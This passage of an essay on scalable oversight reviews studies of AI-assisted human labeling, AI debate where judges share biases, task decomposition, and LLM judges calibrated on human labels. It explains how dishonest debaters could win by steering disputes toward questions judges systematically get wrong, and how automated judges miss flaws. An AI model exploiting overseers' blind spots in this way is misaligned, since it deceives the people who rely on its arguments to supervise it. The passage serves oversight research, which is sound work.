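When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the unsure sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no help at all. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw evidence took part later than the unaided group. Combined accuracy was 90.3% when practiced but unaided people handled the unsure sentences.

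Other experiments found that AI suggestions pull people's labels toward the model's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators moved toward suggested labels without working any faster. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes.

### Debate when judges share a bias

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge picks an answer. The hope is that an honest debater can expose the flaws in a dishonest one's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided.

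Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Across five experiments with 507 people, they arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main comparison, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

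Judges started below chance, so random guessing alone would have produced more than half of the 16-point gain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. If that was the number, the true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Weighted voting by several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among LLM judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

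Some failures come from carelessness. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) examined debates between people in which the judge chose wrongly. The judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of them and had stopped after one round in 25%. Rhetoric or style had swayed the judge in only 8%.

More careful judges could avoid many of those mistakes, but not a bias they all share. If judges consistently favor a certain kind of false claim, debaters trained to win can learn to make such claims. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win.

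One reply is that debaters can narrow a large dispute to a small question, and judges need only be right more often than not on small questions. A majority vote could then correct individual mistakes. But this requires most judges to be right about the particular question the debate ends on. Suppose most people are wrong about only 100 of 10,000 small questions. A dishonest debater who can steer every dispute to one of those 100 will always win.

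*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that asking the same question repeatedly can remove random errors, but a protocol has to ask different questions to get around systematic ones. It proposes letting the opposing debater overturn a small fraction of people's answers, so that a claim wins only if its supporting argument still holds after those changes. This works if people are wrong on no more than that fraction of the questions. But the debaters may produce questions very unlike the ones people normally answer, and a low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little protection.

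### Splitting a task into parts

AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can reliably judge for themselves. An evaluator who can't judge a 100-page report may be able to judge each of its claims. This requires less attention at a time, but someone still has to check that the parts cover the whole task. Some errors also span several parts. OpenAI acknowledges that its work on CriticGPT dealt with errors a critic can point out in one place, and that real mistakes can be spread across an answer.

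People also have to combine the parts correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that methods such as debate may fail on some research tasks because they offer no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Suppose an evaluator reviews a report that a system is safe because it passed five tests. A safe system passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, so one pass triples the odds that the system is safe. If the odds start out even, five independent passes raise the probability of safety to 99.6%. If all five tests share a flaw that makes them pass or fail together, they count as one test, and the probability is only 75%. The evaluator could verify all five results without learning whether the tests share such a flaw.

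### LLM judges calibrated on human labels

A developer can also have people label a sample of outputs, adjust an LLM judge until its scores match their labels, and use it to judge the rest. The judge doesn't get tired, and the developer can average out much of the noise in the labels. But like a reward model, a calibrated judge learns any bias the labelers share. If the labels come from crowdworkers, calibration could also reinforce LLM judges' existing tendency to agree with crowdworkers rather than experts.

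Planted flaws provide a check that doesn't depend on human verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measures how often an automated judge's verdict stays the same after a response has become flawed. A judge may also change its verdict by chance, so the paper corrects for consistency, the rate at which the judge repeats its own verdict on an unchanged response:

flaws overlooked beyond chance = share of verdicts unchanged + consistency − 1

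If a judge is 95% consistent and leaves its verdict unchanged for 14% of flawed responses, subtracting its 5% inconsistency from the 14% leaves 9 percentage points. Across eight judges, this difference ranged from 1 to 12 points. A consistent judge can therefore still overlook flaws, and asking it again won't reveal them.

Asking people to review only the judge's objections leaves the same gap. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing LLM judges of AI agents, people reviewed only records in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This saved effort and showed how often the judges' objections were valid, but not how many errors the judges had missed. If a judge raises 40 objections and people confirm 36, it looks 90% accurate, but if it missed another 60 errors in the records, it found only 36 of 96.
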